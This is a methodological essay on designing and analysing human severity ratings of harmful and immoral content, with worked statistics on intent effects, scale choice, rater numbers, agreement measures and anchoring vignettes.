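In one study, 237 Americans rated stories about harmful and disgusting acts from 0 to 6. Ratings of harmful acts fell from 4.58 when the act was deliberate to 1.73 when it was accidental, and ratings of disgusting acts fell from 4.14 to 1.81. The drops of 2.85 and 2.33 points did not differ significantly. A second study, with 401 people in Britain, found a similarly large drop for strange acts such as drinking urine. The law often takes account of intent for such acts too. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur point to a Hawaiian law against defecating in public that applies only to people who do it intentionally or knowingly, with an exception for medical conditions.

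Intent may still count slightly less for impure acts than for harmful ones. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, kept the 2020 study's 14 pairs, wrote 56 more like them and had 226 people rate the acts. They found a small but statistically significant difference. They calculate that the 2020 study, with only 14 pairs, had at most a 25 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, however many people took part. The difference in the 2020 data also became significant when they reanalysed the answers as ordered options instead of equally spaced numbers.

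So intent matters a good deal even for disgusting acts, and much of the gap in the 2011 study probably came from the choice of stories. That conclusion doesn't extend to incest, because Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur deliberately left out sexual acts. Their raters were British and American, but *Mental states*, a review of this research by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), cites a study in Iran that also found that intent matters equally for disgusting and harmful acts.

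The widest comparison is a 2016 study by Barrett and colleagues of eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur report that people in nine of the ten societies judged deliberate harms such as theft to be worse than accidental ones, but that people in all ten judged breaking a food taboo on purpose to be no worse, or only slightly worse, than breaking it by accident. Kupfer and colleagues object that this study also used few stories, and that they were similar to those in the earlier research.

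People in Los Angeles and Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than people in the small-scale societies did. This doesn't show that some cultures ignore intent, because people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts, as Barrett and Saxe point out in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021).

Research in Madagascar suggests one reason why intent can appear not to matter. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a belief that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple don't know they are related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Yet the same people understand that a couple who didn't know are less to blame. They are thinking about both whose fault it is and what incest means for their society. A single rating can't separate the two, so a low weight for intent may mean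 that annotators were rating the event and not the person.

### Whether everything comes down to harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray doubts that categories such as purity work differently from harm. He thinks people condemn an act because they perceive harm in it, even when it looks victimless to a researcher. If he is right, researchers could replace the categories with a single feature, perceived harm, that has the same weight everywhere. Gray and Keeney showed in 2015 that the purity stories in common use were weirder and less severe than the harm stories, so an apparent difference between categories might only reflect how odd the acts were.

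Some of the evidence supports him. In Sweetman and McManus's study, raters found the impure acts just as harmful, on average, as the acts written to be harmful (0.02 points apart on a seven-point scale). Young and Saxe also mention earlier work in which people who condemned consensual incest often began by saying that it had hurt someone.

But many of those people still insisted that it was wrong after the researchers had assured them that nobody was hurt. Rottman and Young (2019) found that increasing the amount of an act affected judgements of impurity less than judgements of harm, and they argue that a mere trace of impurity is enough for condemnation. Weirdness doesn't fully explain the difference that Sweetman and McManus found, because it persisted with everyday acts such as breaking wind in a subway car or pulling its emergency brake.

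Perceived harm is also an awkward replacement for categories because it is partly a moral judgement itself. Sweetman and McManus's raters thought acts did a full point more harm when they were deliberate, although the stories described much the same consequences. A researcher can tell from a story whether somebody went to hospital, but has to ask people how much harm they perceive. Even if Gray is right about the psychology, researchers still need to know which acts a given population sees as harmful, and categories are a practical way to find out.

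### Ways to draw the categories

Platform rules provide the easiest categories to use, since moderators already sort content by them and each category leads to a decision. For their card-sorting task, Scheuerman and colleagues took 66 kinds of violation from an earlier analysis of 11 platforms' rules and condensed them into 20 categories. But platforms group content by what they intend to do about it, and people may judge it by other criteria. One card covered fraud, misinformation and voter suppression. Another covered the sale of firearms and sex work, which have little in common except that both are illegal or tightly regulated in many places.

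The framework that came out of the interviews uses dimensions that apply across such categories. They include intent, scale, the victim's vulnerability, whether the harm falls on a target or a viewer, the agency of the person harmed (whether they had a choice), the rater's own experience, urgency, and whether the harm is public or private.

Most of these dimensions would work as features in the formula. The framework doesn't assign them weights, but the interviews suggest that the weights vary with the content. Eighteen participants put innocent intent above impact in some cases, mainly for mild content such as nudity. Thirteen put impact first, mainly where the consequences were severe, such as physical harm. Similarly, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues note that serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, but that American law often drops the requirement for offences involving age, such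 as selling alcohol to a minor.

Participants also disagreed about some dimensions. One was inclined to excuse parents who post a picture of their child in the bath, because they mean well, while another worried about what a stranger might do with it. They couldn't agree on whether public or private harm was worse. If half the annotators add a point for harm done in public and the other half subtract one, the average weight is zero, and the feature appears not to matter even though it affects every annotator's rating. It is therefore worth estimating weights for individual annotators, or at least groups of them, before dropping a feature.

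To cover morality more broadly, researchers often use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). These categories include wrongs that platform rules mostly ignore, such as betraying a friend. They also separate concerns that populations share from those they don't. Heiphetz and Young (2014) report that harm matters across cultures and to both liberals and conservatives, while the importance of other concerns varies more between groups.

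It isn't always obvious which foundation an act belongs to. When three annotators sorted the 229 acts in Zhang and colleagues' study, their majority choice differed from the original label for 31. Many acts also raise several concerns. A man who posts a nude photograph of his former girlfriend, for example, hurts her, betrays her trust and, to some people, offends decency.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) builds this overlap into its design. A language model wrote short scenes that each involved one foundation or a pair of them, as a virtue or a vice. Kilov and colleagues crossed the resulting 50 combinations with four social settings: personal relationships, work, society and its institutions, and dealings with outsiders. Most of the 200 cells contain five scenes, for 1,000 in all. They acknowledge that moral foundations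 theory is contested, and use it only to make sure that the scenes cover a wide range.

The social setting is a useful addition because Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues cite evidence that people judge the same wrong less harshly when a friend or relative commits it. A researcher who sorted scenes only by moral foundation might think she was comparing loyalty with fairness when she was really comparing families with workplaces. But the design only helps researchers choose which scenes to write and doesn't measure how people weigh them. Kilov and colleagues use the scenes to test whether irrelevant details distract language models, which doesn't require human ratings. They also used a dictionary of moral words to help select scenes, so the moral point may be plainer in these scenes than in real posts.

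### When categories are too broad or too local

A category that is too broad can hide its worst items. Suppose a platform has a single category for sexual content, containing ten posts. Nine are nude photographs that people shared of themselves, with a mean severity rating of 1.6. The tenth is a photograph posted without the subject's consent, with a mean of 3.6. The category averages 1.8, so if the platform leaves up categories that average below 2, all ten posts stay up. Scheuerman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving non-consensual images a separate card from pornography and from ordinary nudity. Purity is also a doubtful category, because it combines incest with spoiled food, and the best evidence on how people weigh intent covers only the disgusting, non-sexual part.

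Dividing the content more finely also has a drawback, because every new category needs enough items to estimate its own weights, and a few odd stories can easily dominate a small one. Splitting a category makes sense when a feature such as consent has a very different weight in its two halves. If one half is merely more serious, a different base level is enough to account for that.

Categories also reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. Scheuerman and colleagues say that their card for firearms and sex work follows North American views of legality, which they adopted with advisers at a North American technology company. Their experts came from North America, Western Europe and South Asia, but all 12 ordinary users lived in North America. None of the 20 cards mentioned blasphemy, so a participant who thought it worse than nudity could not say so, and adding more annotators would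 not have changed that.

A scheme can also be biased in how it ranks its categories. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg arranged moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles above appeals to convention. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* reports that people in collectivist cultures appeal to convention more often, which makes them look less morally developed on his scale. Critics argue that the scale treats a Western way of arguing as the universal goal. Before settling on categories, researchers can reduce such risks by asking people from the target population to suggest items and sort them into their own groups.

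### Testing the categories on the ratings

She can then check the categories against the ratings. For this she needs stories that vary the same features independently in every category, such as a deliberate and an accidental version of each story. She fits the base level and the weights separately for each category, then uses the weights from one category to predict the ratings in another, on stories she kept out of the fitting.

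In the invented example, she could apply the injury weights (2.2 for intent and 1.0 for a hospital stay) to the food taboo and adjust the base level so that the mean prediction matches the mean rating. The predictions for the four pork items would be 0.6, 1.6, 2.8 and 3.8, while people gave 2.0, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.4. The predictions correlate with the ratings at .94 but are off by one point on average, whereas guessing 2.2 for every item would be off by only 0.1. She should therefore compare the errors with those she gets from using the category's own weights and from guessing its mean.

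If the borrowed weights predict about as well as the category's own, she can treat the two categories as having the same structure. If they do much worse, she should keep the categories separate. If even a category's own weights predict new stories badly, the category is probably too broad or she has left out a feature that matters to people.

The number of stories matters as much as the number of people. Sweetman and McManus calculated that a study needs about 70 stories and 224 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference in the weight people give to intent. Their mixed-effects model lets both the average rating and the effect of intent vary between people and between stories, which makes it harder to mistake one peculiar story for a difference between categories.

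Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the weights are equal. In the 2020 study, intent counted for about half a point more in harmful acts than in disgusting ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0 to 1.1. The difference wasn't significant, but the interval includes a gap of a full point on a seven-point scale. Before merging two categories, researchers should decide how large a gap would matter for their purpose and collect enough ratings to rule out a gap that large.

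## Wording the question and choosing the scale

After sorting her items, the researcher has to decide what to ask about them. In the invented example, she asked how serious it was that someone had posted each item. An annotator could take this to mean how wrong it was to post the item, how much harm it does and to whom, how upsetting it is to see, how much punishment the poster deserves, or how urgently the platform should act.

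The answers can differ widely. People strongly condemned the failed attempt in Young and Saxe's allergy story, although nobody got hurt. Conversely, a parent who posts the wrong dose of a children's medicine by mistake deserves little blame, but a moderator should take the post down at once.

"Harmful" is no clearer than "serious". *DISARM* (2022), a project on the targets of harmful memes, defines harm to include mocking an ideology. An annotator who thinks of harm as injury or lost money would give a meme that did only that a 0.

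Sometimes the wording of the question matters less. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) had 899 people eligible for jury service judge injury claims against companies, rating both how outrageous the company's behaviour was and how severely it deserved punishment. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reports that the two ratings were highly correlated. In a related experiment, people awarded the same punitive damages whether the wrongdoing was easy or hard to detect, which suggests that they were expressing outrage rather than working out what would deter others. But the 1997 study covered only injury claims against companies, and the correlation may not hold for nudity or fraud.

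### Harm to oneself and to others

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, show how much a small change in the question can matter. They recruited 637 people through Prolific, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Each person rated about 50 images, which gave about 32 ratings per image. As in *Whose View of Safety?*, annotators rated how harmful or offensive they found each image and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it, here on a scale from 0 to 4.

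| Annotators | Own view | Guess about others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group, and 79 per cent of individual annotators, expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The differences between groups also depended on the question. Black annotators scored the images 0.39 points higher than White annotators on the first question, but only 0.19 points higher on the second.

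Wang and colleagues tested whether women and Black annotators gave higher ratings because they were more sensitive to images of people like themselves. When they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images, the gap between the two answers was still smaller for women than for men, by almost the same amount as before. Removing the 200 images about race or nationality also made little difference to the comparison between White and non-White annotators. The groups may instead have had different "others" in mind.

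Wang and colleagues call the second answer "harm-to-other", but annotators were rating how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find the image, so the answer is a guess about other people's opinions. Some annotators may have taken "any other people" to mean the most easily offended person they could imagine, which could explain the higher ratings. Wang and colleagues also write that annotators agreed more about harm to themselves, yet the agreement scores they report are higher for the guesses about others (0.66 against 0.57). Neither question covers the harm an image can do to members of a minority who never see it, by making viewers despise them. A researcher who wants to know how much an image hurts the people it shows should name those people in the question.

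Annotators could tick violence, sexual content, stereotypes or other harm as their reason, and could add a comment. Many of the 5,372 comments gave reasons that had little to do with these options. Some people found a badly drawn face disturbing, or thought the distortion meant that the person was in pain. Others judged the user's request, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One annotator called a picture of emaciated people "more sad than harmful". Many comments mentioned fear, even for images that annotators rated as harmless.

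A third of the annotators left no comments, so these reasons aren't a fair sample. But they show that a harm rating can partly measure how well the model draws faces. Wang and colleagues suggest asking about image quality separately. A researcher could also ask separately about the user's request.

### Own views or written rules

The researcher also has to decide whether annotators should give their own views or apply someone else's rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 British crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

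| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what others might think | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full written criteria | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Same as for detailed rules | A one-sentence definition | 73% | 0.15 |

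Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The figures for the own-view group imply that chance alone would produce about 67 per cent agreement. The observed 74 per cent is only a fifth of the way from there to complete agreement, which gives the chance-corrected figure of 0.20. Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the posts were unusually divisive. The levels of agreement don't apply to hate speech in general, but the comparison between the groups is fair.

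Annotators' answers about their own views can show what a population thinks and how much its members disagree. A developer can also use them to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision. They are a poor basis for training a filter to enforce a single policy, because the annotators weren't following a policy.

Rule-based answers suit that job well. When annotators disagree, either somebody has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, and the researcher can fix both problems. Outsiders can also inspect the rules and object to them. But a kappa of 0.78 shows only that people can apply the criteria consistently, and two platforms with opposite rules could both achieve it.

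Adding a sentence of explanation to the question does not guarantee consistent answers. The annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their own views did, and tended to disagree about the same posts. They had probably fallen back on their own opinions. Their labels don't reflect a common standard, but they aren't a clean survey of opinion either, because the annotators had been trying to be objective.

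### Fines, removal costs and upset

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) asked the same people three different questions about severity. The study surveyed 1,696 adults who had used Facebook in the past month, about 200 in each of eight countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. It covered 66 types of harmful content that platforms' rules forbid, including terrorism, drug sales and clickbait.

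Participants imagined seeing an example of each type on Facebook, such as a post claiming that people from a certain country are insects. They then stated:

- how much money, if any, they would fine the person who posted it
- how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other types of content
- how upsetting it was, on a five-option Likert scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

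For the first two, they could enter any sum from zero upwards in their own currency. In a pilot study, rating all 66 types took about half an hour, so in the main survey each person rated 33 chosen at random. Each type therefore received about 100 ratings per country.

One fine was 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, so Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5 per cent of answers. They then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000 and averaged those for the fine and the removal cost to get a severity score. The score did not include the answers about upset.

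Sums of money can reflect more than severity. Someone who opposes fining people for speech may enter zero for content they find appalling, and the quality checks filtered out people who entered zero throughout. Answers about how much Facebook should spend may partly reflect how rich Facebook is. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the size of the company strongly affected the damages people awarded.

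### Whether free numbers reveal more than a Likert scale

Jiang and colleagues argue that a Likert scale understates how much worse the worst content is. Among American participants, child exploitation imagery scored 4.68 for upset and clickbait scored 2.48, a ratio of 1.88. On the severity score, they received 258,633 and 17,453, a ratio of almost 15.

The two ratios come from different questions as well as different scales, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scale. People may think clickbait deserves almost no fine and still find it a little upsetting. A fair test would ask about punishment both in money and on a bounded scale, as the jury researchers did.

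The Likert ratio also depends on how the options are numbered, which is arbitrary. Jiang and colleagues numbered them from 1 to 5. If they had used 0 to 4, the same answers would have averaged 3.68 and 1.48, and the ratio would have been about 2.5.

The ratio of 15 has a similar problem because of the rescaling, which used the formula

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − person's lowest answer) / (person's highest answer − person's lowest answer).

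Suppose someone sets fines of $10 for clickbait, $100 for fake tickets and $1,000 for a death threat. Rescaling turns these into 0, 50,000 and 550,000. The fine for the threat was 100 times the fine for clickbait, but that ratio can't be calculated from the rescaled figures because clickbait is now zero. Clickbait was probably many people's lowest answer, so subtracting each person's lowest answer will have lowered clickbait's average and raised the ratio of 15.

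The result also depends on which items a person saw. If the death threat had not been among this person's 33 items and the fake tickets had drawn the highest fine, the same $100 would have become 550,000 instead of 50,000. Most lists probably included several very serious items, which limits this effect. Researchers can reduce it further by putting the same few items, from mild to very serious, in everyone's list.

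Jiang and colleagues' main finding about the scale is that severity grew exponentially in all eight countries, although the order of the items varied. They sorted each country's 66 scores from lowest to highest and fitted the curve

severity = *A*e<sup>*kx*</sup>,

where *x* is an item's position, from 1 for the mildest to 66 for the worst. For the United States, *A* was 28,545 and *k* was 0.029, so the predicted severity doubles about every 24 places.

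But any set of numbers rises when sorted by size, and it curves upwards if the low values are close together and the high values far apart, as with incomes. The shape of the curve therefore depends on which 66 items were rated as much as on how people perceive severity. If platforms had written 20 more rules against minor nuisances, the curve would have had a different shape, even with the same ratings for the original items.

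The American scores don't follow the curve closely at the ends, either. The curve predicts about 29,400 for the mildest item, which scored 17,453, and about 193,500 for the worst, which scored 258,633. The predicted ratio between them is 6.6, less than half the observed 14.8. Jiang and colleagues report that the curve explains 95 per cent of the variation, but this is weak evidence for an exponential, because a straight line would explain about 94 per cent even if all 66 scores lay exactly on the American curve.

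The complaint about Likert scales is partly right, though. A five-option scale can't separate the most serious items well, because an average of 4.68 leaves little room for anything worse. The numbers people chose freely suggest that they see a few kinds of content as far worse than the rest, but don't show how many times worse.

### Reference points and examples

Another drawback of free numbers is that people use them very differently. In the jury research, people largely agreed when they rated outrage or punishment from 0 to 6, but not when they set damages in dollars. Sunstein gives the example of groups that all rate a company's misconduct at 4 but might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. He blames the lack of a modulus, a reference point for what a number on the scale means. Agreement improves when people have a modulus, or when the scale has an upper limit and verbal labels.

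The 1977 American crime survey gave respondents a modulus, or reference score, by setting a bicycle theft at 10. Jiang and colleagues gave no modulus, so each participant had to decide what counted as a large fine. Taking logarithms of the dollar amounts also helps, because the difference between $1,000 and $10,000 then counts the same as the difference between $10,000 and $100,000. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable.

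Examples can also make ratings on a bounded scale more consistent. Sunstein and colleagues say that people who judge a single case tend to put it near the middle of the scale, and they propose having jurors rank a new case against a fixed set of earlier ones. Sunstein also notes that outrage depends on the cases people have in mind, so a 4 given in a batch of frauds may only mean "bad for a fraud". A researcher who wants to compare fraud with violence should mix the two in one batch.

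But an example can also bias the ratings. If the instructions use a nude photograph to illustrate a 3, annotators will learn to rate nudity at 3, and their ratings will reflect the researcher's opinion instead of their own. It is safer to take examples from outside the content she is studying and to choose ones whose ratings hardly anyone in the target population would dispute.

Annotators who are giving their own views should also answer alone. In a study with about 3,000 people, Sunstein and his collaborators had groups of six agree on a punishment from 0 to 8. Groups usually settled on a punishment harsher than their median rating before the discussion if that median was 4 or more, and on a more lenient one if it was lower. Some builders of hate speech datasets have annotators resolve disagreements by discussion, which makes sense when they are applying rules but would distort a survey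 of opinion.

### How many points on the scale

A scale with a few labelled options is easy to explain, while a wider one allows finer distinctions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models each used all three scales to score 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks covering toxic language, moral choices, summary quality and other subjects. Agreement between the average human and average model scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100. For moral choices, the figures were 0.89, 0.84 and 0.86.

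The differences are small, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The 0 to 5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks, including moral choices, and the other two scales came first on one each. Raters could give fractions, so a 3.7 on the 0 to 5 scale was as precise as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers, and doesn't show that six fixed options work better than eleven.

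Closer agreement with a model also doesn't make a scale better at measuring what people think. The students agreed with each other almost equally well on all three scales. For severity ratings, a short scale with a label on every option is a reasonable default, unless the main purpose is to tell the very worst items apart. The researcher should give the people and the model the same scale.

### Translation

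Survey questions may change meaning in translation. Jiang and colleagues had professionals translate their survey into one language per country, and participants gave sums in the national currency. In India the survey was in Hindi, which many Indians don't speak well. Scale labels are also hard to match, because the usual translation of "very upsetting" may be stronger or weaker than the English.

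Even a well-translated item may describe a concept the reader doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios came from platforms based mostly in the urban United States, and that people elsewhere may not recognise some of these harms. For example, someone who knows nothing about anorexia might look at a picture of it and see only a thin person. A low rating from that person would not mean they think promoting anorexia is harmless. Before the main survey, a few people in each country should explain in their own words what each item describes and why it might be wrong.

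### How many raters per item

Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the range of views on a single item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. Of the 11 datasets on abusive language that they reviewed, nine generally used five or fewer annotators per post. One of the other two had as many as 641 annotators, but only 15 posts.

How many are enough depends on how much people disagree. If the raters are a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for an item's mean extends in each direction by roughly

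1.96 × *s* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of raters and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their ratings spread. In the invented example, *s* is about 0.45 for the threat, where only Carla differed from the others, and about 1.8 for the nude photograph.

| Raters per item | Margin for the threat | Margin for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.4 | ±1.6 |
| 32 | ±0.2 | ±0.6 |
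| 100 | ±0.1 | ±0.4 |
| 300 | ±0.05 | ±0.2 |

With only five raters, the true margins are wider still, because *s* itself is uncertain. For a margin of 0.2 points, the researcher needs about 20 raters for the threat but more than 300 for the photograph. She can start with 20 or 30 raters per item and recruit more for the items they disagree on. Extra raters make the mean more precise, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative pool.

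Ranking many items takes more raters than telling a few apart. Jiang and colleagues' American raters gave the 66 types average upset ratings from 2.48 to 4.68, so neighbouring types were only about 0.03 points apart on average. With 100 raters and a standard deviation of 1, each average has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, or roughly six places in the ranking, in either direction.

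## Telling disagreement apart from noise and scale habits

Two posts can have the same mean rating for very different reasons. Suppose ten annotators rate two posts, one in which someone sells a used phone without mentioning a scratch and another in which a woman shares a nude photograph of herself. The table shows how many annotators chose each rating.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
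|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched phone | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Nude photograph | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The mean describes the phone ratings well, but nobody gave the photograph a 2. If the researcher stores only the means, a model trained on them will learn to give the photograph a 2, and later users of the data can't recover the split.

Storing every rating solves that problem but doesn't explain why the ratings differ. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into flaws in the task (such as unclear instructions or careless annotators), ambiguity in the text, and differences in perspective. Scale habits are another cause. Only a difference in perspective can be a moral disagreement, so a researcher needs to know how much of the spread comes from the other causes before reporting that people disagree about right and wrong.

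### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like Fleiss' kappa, it corrects for chance, but it can also take account of how far apart two ratings are, and it works when each annotator has rated only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For numerical ratings, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings.

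Among the five annotators, the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same post is 0.4 for the threat, 6.6 for the nude photograph and 0.6 for the fake tickets, or 2.53 overall. Between any two of the 15 ratings, whatever the post, the average is 3.94. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.53/3.94 = 0.36. Without the photograph it would be 0.67, so the photograph accounts for much of the disagreement.

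Alpha can also be low because the items are too similar. Suppose the same five people rate three threats, and each threat gets four 4s and one 3. The raters nearly agree, yet alpha is −0.17, because two ratings of the same threat differ as much as two ratings of different threats. A low alpha in a dataset of only very serious content therefore doesn't prove that the raters disagree.

Published alphas for subjective judgements are often low. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset annotated by a sample that matched the American population in sex, age and race. Alpha was 0.29 for the offensiveness of Reddit comments and 0.43 for the politeness of emails. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* reports an alpha of −0.032 among people who guessed how many others would accept the rules in Social Chemistry. Alpha alone can't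 show whether those people had very different ideas of public opinion or thought nearly all the rules equally acceptable.

### Asking the same person twice

To measure noise directly, the researcher can ask the annotators to rate some items again after a week or two. Suppose six of the ten change their rating of the phone by one point, and four change their rating of the photograph by one point. The average squared change is 0.6 for the phone and 0.4 for the photograph. Each change includes noise from two ratings, so she halves these averages to get the noise in one rating, which is 0.3 for the phone and 0.2 for the photograph.

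She can compare this with the variance of the original ratings (the square of the standard deviation), which is 0.44 for the phone and 3.78 for the photograph. Noise accounts for about two-thirds of the variance for the phone but only about 5 per cent for the photograph, so the split over the photograph is stable.

Annotators who give the same ratings when asked again may still disagree with each other for reasons that aren't moral. One may misunderstand the question the same way both times, and another may click 0 for everything. Annotators may also remember their first answers, which makes the noise look smaller than it is, or sincerely change their minds, which makes it look larger.

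Asking people how confident they are isn't a good substitute for a second rating. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, a task with no moral content. Their confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed (a correlation of −0.09).

### Dividing the variation

With many items and many annotators, a mixed-effects model can estimate several sources of variation at once. In a simple version,

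rating = overall mean + item + group + person + person's response to this item + error.

Each term raises or lowers the rating. The item term is positive for posts that people generally rate as more serious. The group term covers differences between the average ratings of, say, older and younger people, and the person term covers individuals who rate everything higher or lower than others in their group. The researcher can then compare how much each term varies. These figures are invented:

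| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.00 | 50% |
| Group | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Person | 0.30 | 15% |
| Person's response to particular items | 0.40 | 20% |
| Error | 0.25 | 12.5% |

The fourth row is where most moral disagreement would appear, for example if someone is lenient about fraud but strict about nudity. A dataset with one rating per person per item can't separate this row from error. The two would form a single remainder of 32.5 per cent, and a careless reader might dismiss all of it as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which proposes models of this kind for human labels, likewise includes a separate term for a person's response to an item only where the data permit.

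Groups can also differ on particular items without differing on average. If one group rates racist jokes a point higher than another group does and blasphemy a point lower, its group term may be close to zero. Unless the researcher adds a term for each group's response to each item or category, she could miss a gap like the one between Black and White raters over the "lynching tree" conversation.

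Leaving out the person term creates a different problem. Suppose 20 older people each rate 50 comments. A simple regression treats these as 1,000 independent answers, even though a few unusually strict people could raise the whole group's average. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compares a simple regression with a mixed-effects model that allows for differences between annotators and between tweets. The mixed-effects model fitted the labels much better and showed no significant effect of gender.

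### Scale habits and anchoring vignettes

A high person term can mean that someone has strict moral views or merely that they tend to choose high numbers. Survey researchers try to tell these apart with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that everyone rates along with the real items. People should agree about the cases described, so differences in their ratings indicate differences in how they use the scale.

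Ben and Carla, two of the five annotators, disagreed about all three posts. Suppose they also rate three thefts:

| | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| *Vignette:* someone steals a chocolate bar | 1 | 0 |
| *Vignette:* someone steals a bicycle | 3 | 2 |
| *Vignette:* someone robs a stranger at knifepoint | 4 | 3 |
| Fake tickets | 3 | 2 |
| Threat | 4 | 3 |
| Nude photograph | 1 | 4 |

Ben rates every vignette one point higher than Carla. Both rate the fake tickets the same as the bicycle and the threat the same as the robbery, so their disagreement about those posts looks like a scale habit. But Ben rates the photograph the same as the chocolate bar, while Carla rates it above the robbery. Lowering Ben's ratings by a point would remove the disagreements over the tickets and the threat, but widen the gap over the photograph from three points to four.

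The researcher can avoid assuming a constant shift by recording only where each post falls among a person's own vignettes, such as below the chocolate bar, level with it, or between it and the bicycle. This is safer because people may stretch or compress the scale as well as shift it. But it can't recover distinctions that the scale left a person no room to make. Ben already gave the robbery a 4, so he would have to give anything worse a 4 too.

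The method relies on two assumptions. Each person must use the scale in the same way for the vignettes and the posts, and everyone must agree on how serious each vignette is. The second is hard to guarantee for moral questions. If Carla really thinks theft is less serious than Ben does, the correction treats part of a moral disagreement as a scale habit. Vignettes from several content categories help distinguish the two. If Ben also rates vignettes about violence and lying a point higher than Carla does, a scale habit becomes more likely, although he could still be stricter about everything.

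A simpler correction is to subtract each person's average from all their ratings. This removes any real difference in overall strictness, and it makes the ratings of people who happened to receive more serious items too low. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, argues that people learn both which concerns matter and how strongly to react to them through the same upbringing. If so, any correction for strong reactions may also remove part of what makes a group's moral outlook distinctive.

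### Whether a group's higher scores mean more severe items

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compares groups without assuming they all use the scale the same way. It analyses the ratings of AI-generated images from *Whose View of Safety?*, in which crowd raters scored each image from 0 to 4 and trained raters used guidelines to mark it safe or unsafe. Mishra and colleagues divided the crowd into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, such as young Latino men, and used each group's most common score for an image as the group's score.

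They then compared the scores with each of two references that used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". One was the trained raters' verdicts, and the other came from everyone in the crowd outside the group under examination. To convert crowd scores into these labels, they set the lowest unsafe score at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and averaged the results.

Their starting point is Precision(*s*), the share of the images a group scored *s* that the reference calls unsafe. Suppose two groups rate the same 100 images, of which the reference calls 50 unsafe:

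| Score | Group A: images | Unsafe | Precision | Group B: images | Unsafe | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

In Group A, each step up the scale indicates a higher probability that an image is unsafe, while in Group B only the step from 0 to 1 does.

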